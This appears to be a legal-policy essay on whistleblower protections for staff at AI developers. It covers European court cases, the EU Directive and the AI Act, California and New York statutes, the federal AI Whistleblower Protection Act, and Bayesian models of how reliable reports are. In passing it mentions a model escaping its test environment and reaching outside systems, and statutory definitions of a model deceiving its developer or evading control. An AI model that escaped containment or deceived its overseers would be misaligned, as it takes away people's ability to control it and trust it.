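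Chesterton does not require the worker to show that the public interest outweighs confidentiality. British tribunals consider confidentiality mainly when the worker discloses to someone other than the employer or the regulator. The European Court of Human Rights weighs the public interest directly against confidentiality.

### Six criteria from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe, including Britain and every EU country. An employee cannot sue a company there, but can argue that the state's courts failed to protect freedom of expression when they upheld a dismissal or punished a leak.

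The court first set out how it would judge leaks from the workplace in Guja v. Moldova in 2008. Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the prosecutor general's office, had given a newspaper letters suggesting that politicians were interfering in a criminal case. He lost his job and won in Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) restates the six criteria from his case:

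- whether the person had another channel for the disclosure
- the public interest in the information
- the authenticity of the information
- the harm to the employer
- whether the person acted in good faith
- the severity of the punishment

Good faith here includes motive as well as honest belief. The judges ask whether the person wanted personal advantage or bore a grudge, and they treat the choice of audience as evidence of intent. They consider all the criteria before deciding and rank none above the others.

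Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse at a company mostly owned by the state of Berlin, took her concerns to an authority and won on these criteria. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) recounts that between January 2003 and October 2004 she and her colleagues repeatedly told managers that they were short-staffed and that care was poorly documented. A medical inspection also found serious shortcomings. Heinisch then made a criminal complaint, prosecutors dropped it, and the company dismissed her. The German courts ultimately upheld the dismissal, but the European Court unanimously found a violation of her freedom of expression, according to its press release, *Dismissal of geriatric nurse after bringing criminal complaint against employer* (2011). Her complaint had a factual basis even though prosecutors dropped it, and she had gone to her managers first.

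Lothar Gawlik was just as sincere, but he lost his case. He was deputy chief physician at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. In September 2014 he searched its electronic files and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior was practising active euthanasia, told the head of a parliamentary committee the same day and went to prosecutors two days later. He soon added six more patients. He knew the electronic files were incomplete but never opened the paper ones, which recorded the patients' pain and breathing difficulties. Two outside experts, one reporting to the hospital and the other to the investigating judge, cleared his superior. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice.

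In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the dismissal of a hospital doctor who had reported his superior to prosecutors. The court accepted that Gawlik had acted in good faith, but found that he had not checked his evidence as far as the circumstances allowed. It left open whether he should have reported internally first, so the order in which he chose his recipients did not decide the case. Reporting internally would have been awkward, because his superior alone had handled reports to the hospital's anonymous channel until the summer of 2014, and it is unclear when staff learned that three other people had taken over.

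A mistaken report can badly hurt an innocent colleague even when it goes to officials bound by confidentiality, because prosecutors act on what they hear. A week after Gawlik's complaint, police seized the patients' files and questioned his superior, and the local press repeatedly reported on the investigation. Demanding this much of someone who reported confidentially may still seem harsh. A Liechtenstein appeal court thought so and awarded him 125,000 Swiss francs, but a higher court reversed the decision.

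The case also clarifies that whether an employee's belief is reasonable depends partly on evidence the employee could easily have looked up. Suppose a tester at an AI company sees on a dashboard that a model passed a safety test only after somebody removed the hardest questions. If the full log is one click away and explains the removal, the tester should read it before calling a regulator. If the company has locked the log, the tester has already done what the circumstances allow. None of these judgments makes clear what a tester should do if opening the log would mean breaking an access rule.

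### Leaking what is legal

Raphaël Halet's case is closer to the situation of many AI staff, because the conduct he revealed was lawful. He worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist two covering letters and fourteen tax returns of multinational companies. A former PwC employee had already leaked documents about the country's tax deals, and a television programme had covered them. PwC dismissed Halet, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. They reasoned that his documents added no "essential, new and previously unknown information", so the damage to PwC outweighed the value of disclosing them.

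The Grand Chamber, the court's panel for its most important cases, disagreed by twelve votes to five. It also refined the Guja criteria, and its changes to three of them matter most for AI developers.

In Halet v. Luxembourg, the European Court of Human Rights relaxed the preference for reporting internally first. The judges reasoned that Halet would have gained nothing by alerting his superiors to the firm's normal business, which was legal and which they had chosen. In such a case, an employee may report outside the company first, to the media if necessary. Some of the staff who told Axios about unreleased models that were hard to contain could use this argument. If it is lawful to train such models and the executives have decided to do it, the executives would learn nothing new from an internal report.

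The judges also held that the public interest is greatest when the information reveals something unlawful, smaller when it reveals conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and smallest when it only contributes to a public controversy about whether there is any harm. They described the last category in terms of how public authorities function, but added that the conduct of private companies can also be of public interest. They also held that the information need not be new, because people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. A second tester who confirms an earlier leak about the same model can therefore still serve the public interest.

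The judges now weigh the public interest in a disclosure against all the harm it does, including harm to third parties and to the public. In Halet's case, this meant the damage to the clients' reputations, the breach of professional secrecy and the theft of the data. They still found that the public interest was greater. In an AI case, the harm would include any help the leak gave to attackers, such as the exact method for getting past a model's safeguards.

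Four of the five dissenting judges objected that almost anything can feed a public controversy, including a politician's health or bank balance, which doctors and bankers must keep secret. They also thought potential whistleblowers could no longer tell in advance whether the law would protect them. Their complaint about vagueness is fair, because an engineer can usually find out whether the company has broken a law but has to guess what judges will consider "reprehensible". Still, a rule that covered only illegal conduct would leave out most of what worries AI staff, since legislators have written few laws about the most capable models.

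Delay makes the uncertainty worse. The Strasbourg court ruled on Heinisch's dismissal after about six years and on Gawlik's after more than six. Halet leaked his documents in 2012 and won in 2023. An AI researcher who loses a job and unvested shares cannot rely on a judgment that may come a decade later, so these cases matter mainly as guidance for national courts and legislators.

The cases show how judges weigh the conditions against one another. Sincerity did not make up for Gawlik's failure to check a file, and theft did not outweigh the value of Halet's documents. But the cases cannot show whether such rules produce better reports. Courts hear only from people who were punished and were able to spend years on a lawsuit, which leaves out people such as a nurse who read about Heinisch and decided to keep quiet. After Gawlik's defeat, doctors may check their evidence more carefully or may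 report less, and the ruling does not show which.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The EU adopted its own rules, Directive 2019/1937, in October 2019, and member states had to put them into national law by December 2021. The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, data protection and network security. Breaches include both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The Directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers, so it could cover a researcher who resigns before reporting a breach.

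The European Court of Human Rights reproduces the Directive's main provisions in its Halet judgment. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and fell within the Directive's scope. Honest mistakes do not remove protection, and people may report reasonable suspicions without proof, though not unsubstantiated rumours. Their motive is irrelevant. Whether Gawlik would have won under these rules is debatable. His suspicion made sense on the electronic files alone, but the Directive refers to the information available to the person, and the paper files were also available to him.

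Under Article 10 of the Directive, staff can report internally first or go directly to an authority. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reports where the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. Internal reporting remains optional, so an employee who skips the company's hotline keeps full protection. The Directive does not impose De George's original requirement that engineers exhaust internal channels first. Its approach is better suited to AI developers, since the employee who faces retaliation is usually best placed to judge the risk.

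The Directive also requires the employer to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An authority has the same deadlines, but may take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Without these deadlines, a company could keep an employee who reported internally first waiting indefinitely.

Protection for going public is much harder to get. Article 15 of the Directive protects a person who has already reported to an authority, with or without first reporting internally, and has seen no appropriate action within the time limit. An employee who has told only the company does not meet this condition, however long the company has ignored the report. British law is more lenient here, because an earlier report to the employer meets a precondition, and the tribunal then decides whether going public was reasonable.

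Someone who reports internally, waits three months, and then gives an authority six months has waited about nine months. An AI developer can release several models in that time, so the exceptions matter a great deal. A person may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible. The publication of a dangerous model's weights would fit this exception well. They may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

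Both exceptions still require a breach. An employee who warns the press about a lawful danger has to rely on national law or on the Strasbourg criteria, which include motive. In Halet, the intervening group Whistleblower Netzwerk warned about this kind of conflict between the court's approach and the Directive. Oddly, a resentful engineer keeps full protection when reporting a minor breach of product-safety rules, but the resentment may count against them when they reveal a far graver danger that no rule forbids.

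The Directive also protects people from liability for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employee who sends the AI regulator the test results for one model should meet this condition, but would have trouble explaining why it was necessary to send the source code for every model as well.

### How the AI Act applies the Directive

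Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the general start date given in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 87 or its start date.

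The postponement matters little for staff at frontier developers, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. Insiders had to rely mostly on confidentiality for the first eight months. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission warned that the Directive would not automatically protect reports about the AI Act until August 2026, though a report that also concerned product safety or privacy might already qualify.

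The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use the AI Office's channel. They can stay anonymous while they report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive the reports and need the person's consent before they share identifying details. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back within three months, or six at most. AIWI had advised on the channel's policies and rates it highly, but acknowledges that it is not yet known whether the office can enforce the law well.

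The separate complaints form for members of the public is not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, so an insider who used it by mistake would have to give a name and contact details.

The AI Office invites more kinds of reports than the law protects. AIWI quotes the office as welcoming information about possible violations and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee can report a danger even if no rule has been broken, and the office can read the report and give advice. But the Directive's ban on retaliation covers only people with reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach.

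The gap is narrower in practice because Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that knows its model helps people make biological weapons and does nothing about it has therefore probably broken the law. An employee who reasonably believes this keeps protection even if the AI Office later decides that the company did enough. The gap remains for a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release but accepts that the company has met all its legal duties.

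The Act also may not cover some models that a company uses only internally. Its duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and its preamble suggests that they do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. A model that escapes its test environment and attacks an outside company would be hard to describe as purely internal. A warning would be most useful before anything has gone wrong, but a staff member who is worried about a powerful model at that stage has a weaker claim.

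Member states may protect more than the Directive requires, and some do. Irish law, like British law, lets workers report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it breaks no rule. Several American AI companies have offices in Dublin, so two employees of the same company could send the AI Office the same warning about a lawful danger, and only the one in Ireland might be protected from dismissal.

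The July 2026 regulation also made the AI Office more useful to people who fear that their employer will destroy evidence. When a company builds both the model and the product, as with most chatbots from frontier developers, the office can usually order it to keep documents and explain its systems. The office can also enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent experts to help interpret what it finds. These powers support the advice to go to an authority rather than a newspaper when logs might disappear, at least if the office can reach the logs or the people who understand them.

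By December 2026 Article 87 had applied for only four months, so courts had not had time to settle what counts as "reasonable grounds" when the evidence is a model's behaviour. For most frontier staff, the more immediate limit is where they work. AIWI notes that an employee in California can report confidentially through the AI Office's channel but has no European protection against retaliation, and so must rely on American law if the company finds out.

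## American law and the statutes written for AI staff

The United States has no general whistleblower law like the EU's Directive or the British Act. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, by default, no federal statute protects private employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has protected workers one industry at a time, covering railway workers and food packers but not AI staff. A researcher in San Francisco has to rely on state law or on court-made rules against dismissals that violate public policy, and it is hard to predict how a judge will apply those rules to a new kind of case.

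### General laws in California and New York

The main protection for most staff at frontier AI companies is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most of these companies have their headquarters in California. The section (available on FindLaw) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, and may go to the government without telling the company first. The employer also may not retaliate against someone it merely suspects of reporting, or against a whistleblower's relative.

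Employees keep this protection even when they misread the law. CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025) describes Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce, in which a worker who believed that colleagues earned more for similar work contacted the state's Labor Commissioner. The Court of Appeal held that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a statute. AI staff may need this rule more than most employees, because courts have barely begun to interpret the new AI statutes.

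The section leaves out dangers that break no law, and it also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching trade secret confidentiality. A company could describe almost everything a tester knows about an unreleased model as a trade secret. The federal immunity for confidential reports of illegality should stop the company from suing over a careful report, but it does not by itself give a fired tester the job back. The safest report describes the violation and includes only the technical detail the agency needs.

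New York protects reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. Section 740 of its Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, treat New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is another exception. According to the Institute for Law & AI, its statute protects any employee with a good-faith (honest) belief that the employer's activity poses such a danger.

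New York also has an internal-first rule. The law protects a report to a public body only if the employee has made a good-faith effort, meaning an honest attempt, to tell a supervisor and has given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the practice. Telling one supervisor is enough, which is far easier than De George's climb to the board. The employee may skip this step in five situations:

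- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead someone to destroy evidence or conceal the practice
- one could reasonably expect the practice to endanger a child's welfare
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act

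The exception for imminent danger matters most for AI, but it is also the riskiest to use because the danger apparently has to be real. A tester who believes on good evidence that next week's release will help people build weapons, and turns out to be wrong, might lose protection for going straight to the state. Fear of dismissal is not one of the exceptions. The law forbids the employer to punish someone for telling a supervisor, but an employee who expects punishment anyway still has to tell the supervisor first and sue if punished. A successful employee can win reinstatement, lost pay and, if the violation was wilful, punitive damages. An employee whose claim had no basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

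The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law passed in 2010, bans retaliation against people who report violations of securities law, but it does not protect those who report only to their employer. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about possible violations, and the company fired him. He sued under Dodd-Frank. But he had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that nothing prevented him from doing so. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him, holding that the ban does not extend to someone who has not reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

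The law firm Morrison & Foerster observed that most whistleblower reports had come from people who reported only internally. The ruling therefore gives a well-advised employee a reason to contact the SEC before, or at the same time as, telling a manager. This is a poor result for anyone who wants companies to hear of problems first. Somers might have used the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but he did not file the required administrative complaint within 180 days of his dismissal.

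Securities law can matter to AI staff when a company misleads investors about safety. Staff have also used it to challenge restrictive contracts. After the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, lawyers for current and former staff wrote to the SEC arguing that the agreements broke its rules, one of which bars companies from impeding contact with the agency.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is meant to protect people who report dangers that break no law. It requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and it added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code to protect their staff. How much protection a staff member gets depends on their job.

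LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. Every employee with a California employment contract is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, because section 1102.5 already covers violations of any statute. Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The term is defined on FindLaw as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that causes harm, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

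The leader of a team that tests models for biological risk is clearly a covered employee. It is less clear whether the definition covers the engineer who maintains that team's servers or the researcher who trains the model. A salesperson copied into an email thread by mistake is almost certainly not covered. The statute therefore offers the least protection to people who discover a danger by accident, and they may also be the people the company has done the least to keep quiet.

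To qualify, the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged sixty people to kill themselves in sixty separate conversations would probably not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI gave a model that provides excellent guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks as an example of a danger that an early draft left out, and the enacted list does not include conventional explosives either.

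Legal protection can depend on which colleague receives the report. Section 1107.1 protects a report to a superior, or to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate. The corresponding wording in section 1102.5 is only "another employee". Read literally, section 1107.1 might not protect a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law to a company lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents. The anonymous channel that large developers must run avoids this difficulty, so it is a safer first step than an informal conversation.

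Section 1107.1 is otherwise strong. Under the text on FindLaw, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, on a showing of reasonable cause, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. Section 1107.1 also has no trade secret exclusion like the one in section 1102.5, which could make it much more useful to a tester whose evidence is technical.

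Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to California's AI law had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists several of the changes, including the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. This change is the hardest to defend, because a contractor who tests a model sees the same results as an employee who does, and New York protects both.

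The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. They send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so staff may be the only people who can compare a summary with what happened. But section 1107.1 does not list that office as a recipient of employees' reports, so an employee who told it about a danger that broke no law would have weaker protection than one who told the attorney general the same thing.

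SB 53 still gives safety staff a real protection that they did not have before, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the result. The draft that the Institute for Law & AI examined required a risk to more than 100 people, and the enacted version requires a risk to more than 50. The draft also protected reports of false statements about severe risks, while the final law protects reports of any violation of SB 53. The law also created new duties whose breach most of their colleagues can report, but it does not protect those colleagues when they report a danger that breaches none of these duties.

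### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would remove many of these distinctions. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role.

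Staff could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. They could also report an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief would be enough in each case.

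The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also appears in the law that protects federal civil servants. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe, so it is much broader than SB 53's threshold and would cover the model that helps people make conventional explosives. They also consider an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could break out of its test environment, as one later did when it reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether that employee could have warned the government safely under current law, but the bill is designed to cover such a warning.

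In July 2026 AIWI published an analysis of the bill, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In it, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond". They object that the whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, that nobody has defined an appropriate response, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence.

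They somewhat overstate the burden of proof. The bill protects a reasonable belief, so an employee would need only reasonable grounds for thinking the company's response inadequate. But the bill's wording also creates a timing problem. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model gives dangerous help and tells a manager that afternoon. If the company fires the tester on Tuesday, before it has failed to respond to anything, it can argue that the Monday report described a danger and not a "violation". A court might well reject this argument as contrary to the bill's purpose, but nobody should have to rely on that. For a danger that breaks no law, the wording could in effect require employees to report internally first, without the exceptions that New York lists.

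Deleting the disputed words seems right. Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the words, but there is a small one. AI companies deliberately look for dangers, and a good testing team will find serious ones in an early version of a model so that colleagues can fix them before release. Without the disputed words, the bill would protect someone who told Congress about a danger that the company had found, recorded and was already fixing. However, an unnecessary confidential report only takes some of an official's time and causes the company some trouble, while an employee who stays silent because the law is unclear may leave a real danger in place.

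Under the bill, staff could report first to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. An employee who told only a manager would still be protected, unlike the employee in Digital Realty. The bill does not create an office to receive reports, though the Institute for Law & AI considers one essential. A member of Congress can hold a hearing but may have no staff who can interpret an evaluation log.

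The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If a tester gives secret test results to an official to report a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to every kind of report the bill covers.

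Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out.

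Double pay may not cover what an AI engineer loses. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, and salary was half the total, doubling a year's lost salary would give the engineer roughly one year's ordinary pay. It would not replace shares due to vest in later years. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also want courts to be able to order reinstatement during a case, as California's can. A court victory three years later may come too late for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, and they want to stop employers from using a worker's visa as a threat.

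### Whether to protect disclosure to the press

S.1792 does not mention disclosure to the press or the public. European and British law both protect some such disclosures on strict conditions, and AIWI wants Congress to do something similar. Its proposal would protect a person who goes public in any of these circumstances:

- they have reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period
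- they reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health
- they reasonably believe that reporting internally or externally would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence

The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that staff must otherwise choose between staying in official channels that have demonstrably failed and going public and losing all protection. Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter that it was cancelling some marshals' overnight missions. Gitau and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they call such protection unprecedented in the United States, though extending it to a private company's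 secrets would be new.

Those secrets are the main reason for caution. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overbroad law could protect disclosures that help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. AIWI's exclusion for classified information would not prevent this, because a method for getting past a model's safeguards is unlikely to be classified. A better rule would protect only as much detail as the public needs to understand the danger. An employee could then say that a model had failed a weapons test without publishing the prompts that made it fail.

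The condition on futility and retaliation is also too loose. Its "or" could allow an employee who expects retaliation from a manager to go straight to a newspaper, even if the attorney general would have listened and kept the report confidential. Congress could fix this by requiring that the condition hold for both the internal and the official routes. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that companies would worry less about their secrets if a government channel were the only protected route. But staff would then have no protected option when officials did nothing, which is when the argument for going public is strongest.

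AIWI presents protected public disclosure as a nimble alternative to burdensome regulation of companies. This is the least convincing part of its argument, because relying on employees to risk their careers is a poor substitute for regular inspection. Protection for going public makes more sense as a safeguard for when regulation fails.

### The bill in December 2026

Neither S.1792 nor the related amendment had become law by early December 2026. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, still listed that as the latest action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's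 best chance of reaching a vote.

In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's bill may have been one of the two.

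A separate House proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the draft was split into smaller bills to get it through several committees. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, but Obernolte said that they could be recombined for a vote in December. The smaller bills include the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, report incidents and accept independent review.

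The draft would also override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Trahan's office, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Even if whistleblower protections survived, a right to report violations would be little use without a law to violate. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) urged Congress to pass S.1792 "in addition, and never instead of" state protections. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of the gap by creating federal duties, and employees could report breaches of them under S.1792. Staff would be much worse off if Congress passed the override without either bill.

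The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year-end defence bill was still pending in early December. If S.1792 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Support from both parties makes reintroduction likely, but AI staff cannot rely on it when planning a disclosure.

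In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's secure and confidential portal. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the laws she could enforce include a state law on data security and a federal law against hacking. From 1 January 2027 she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents.

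Her invitation does not remove the conditions in section 740, so an employee in New York still has to tell a supervisor first unless an exception applies. If a safety tester in San Francisco used the portal, section 1102.5 should protect a tip about a breach of the law, because it covers reports of illegality to any government agency. But the attorney general named in section 1107.1 is presumably California's, so a tip to New York about a lawful danger might not qualify. The tester would do better to send that tip to California's attorney general.

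### One missing set of results, four recipients

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in California reads her company's latest safety report. According to the report, the model passed all forty runs of a test that checks whether it will help with biological weapons. The internal log contains six more runs, all of which the model failed.

Before telling anyone, she should check why the six runs were discarded. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts honest and reasonable ones, and that exemption may apply if a colleague discarded the runs because a server had crashed. If the log contains no record of a crash and the runs look normal, she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, even if it later turns out to have a good explanation.

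She tells her manager. Section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job is, because she is reporting a suspected violation. If she is a covered employee, section 1107.1 protects her too. In New York, section 740 would cover the same conversation if she reasonably believed that the omission was illegal or that the model posed a substantial and specific danger. The RAISE Act, which would make the omission a violation, would not yet be in force. Dodd-Frank would help her only if she told the SEC that the report had misled investors.

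Her manager replies that the report is "accurate enough" and that nobody will change it. She then takes the matter to the state attorney general. California law would have allowed this on the first day. In New York, the conversation with her manager counts as notice, and the reply is good evidence that the company had a chance to correct the report. She sends the attorney general's office the published page, the run numbers and a short explanation, in confidence, and leaves out the prompts. This keeps her close to the terms of the federal trade-secret immunity and gives the office enough information to demand the full log.

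The attorney general's staff do not understand the test, so she considers asking an outside evaluator that already works with the company. None of the statutes lists evaluators as recipients, and the trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, not to technical experts. She is safe only if the company has authorised staff to discuss such results with the evaluator. S.1792 might protect her if the evaluator counted as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but many evaluators work in unpaid partnerships, and the argument might fail. She could ask the attorney general's office to consult the evaluator. She could also use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information.

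The evaluator's staff would be in an even weaker position if they discovered the omission. They are not the developer's employees, so Gitau and colleagues conclude that S.1792 would not protect them against the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court set a precedent in Lawson v. FMR when it extended Sarbanes-Oxley's protection to employees of a public company's contractors.

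Months pass without action, and the engineer gives the story to a newspaper. None of these statutes protects that disclosure. She could argue that her dismissal violated public policy, but the outcome would be hard to predict. Under AIWI's proposal she would probably have protection, since she had reported internally and externally and had waited.

| Recipient | California section 1102.5 | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | New York section 740, for a colleague there | S.1792, if Congress passed it |
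|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, if she reasonably suspects illegality | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Yes, for suspected illegality or danger | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a danger |
| Attorney general | Yes, without telling the company first | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Yes, after telling a supervisor or under an exception | Yes for the US Attorney General, on the same grounds; less clear for a state's |
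| Outside evaluator | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Newspaper | No | No | No | No |

The newspaper story could also weaken her protection for the earlier steps. If the company dismisses her the day after the story appears, she can still argue under section 1107.1 that her report to the attorney general contributed to the decision. But the company can now argue that it would have dismissed anyone who gave confidential results to a reporter, and the section allows it to prove an independent reason of that kind. It would have had a much harder time finding such a reason if it had dismissed her a week before the story appeared.

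## Models and experiments on honest, mistaken and false reports

An official who receives a warning about an AI model usually cannot tell at first whether it is true. The sender may be right, may have honestly misread the evidence, or may be lying. The legal standard of reasonable belief is meant to protect the first two senders but not the third, yet all three can send identical warnings. Economists have studied this problem with formal models of how people would act under a given rule, and with experiments in which students play employers, employees and investigators for small sums of money.

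### How much a report proves

Some invented numbers illustrate the official's problem. Suppose AI companies make 10,000 decisions about releasing or using a model, and 500 of them, or 5%, involve a serious breach. Staff report 60% of the breaches, which makes 300 true reports. They also report 3% of the 9,500 sound decisions, by mistake or out of malice, which makes 285 false alarms. The probability that a given report is true follows from Bayes' rule:

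P(breach | report) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 51%

A report therefore raises the probability of a breach from 5% to about 51%. Staff seldom raise false alarms, but sound decisions outnumber breaches by nineteen to one, so nearly half of reports are false alarms.

Suppose fear of dismissal stops half of the true reports and none of the false ones, perhaps because people with a grudge are leaving anyway. The official then receives 150 true reports and 285 false ones, and the probability that a report is true falls to about 35%. Silence also becomes less reassuring, because the chance that an unreported decision involves a breach rises from about 2% to almost 4%.

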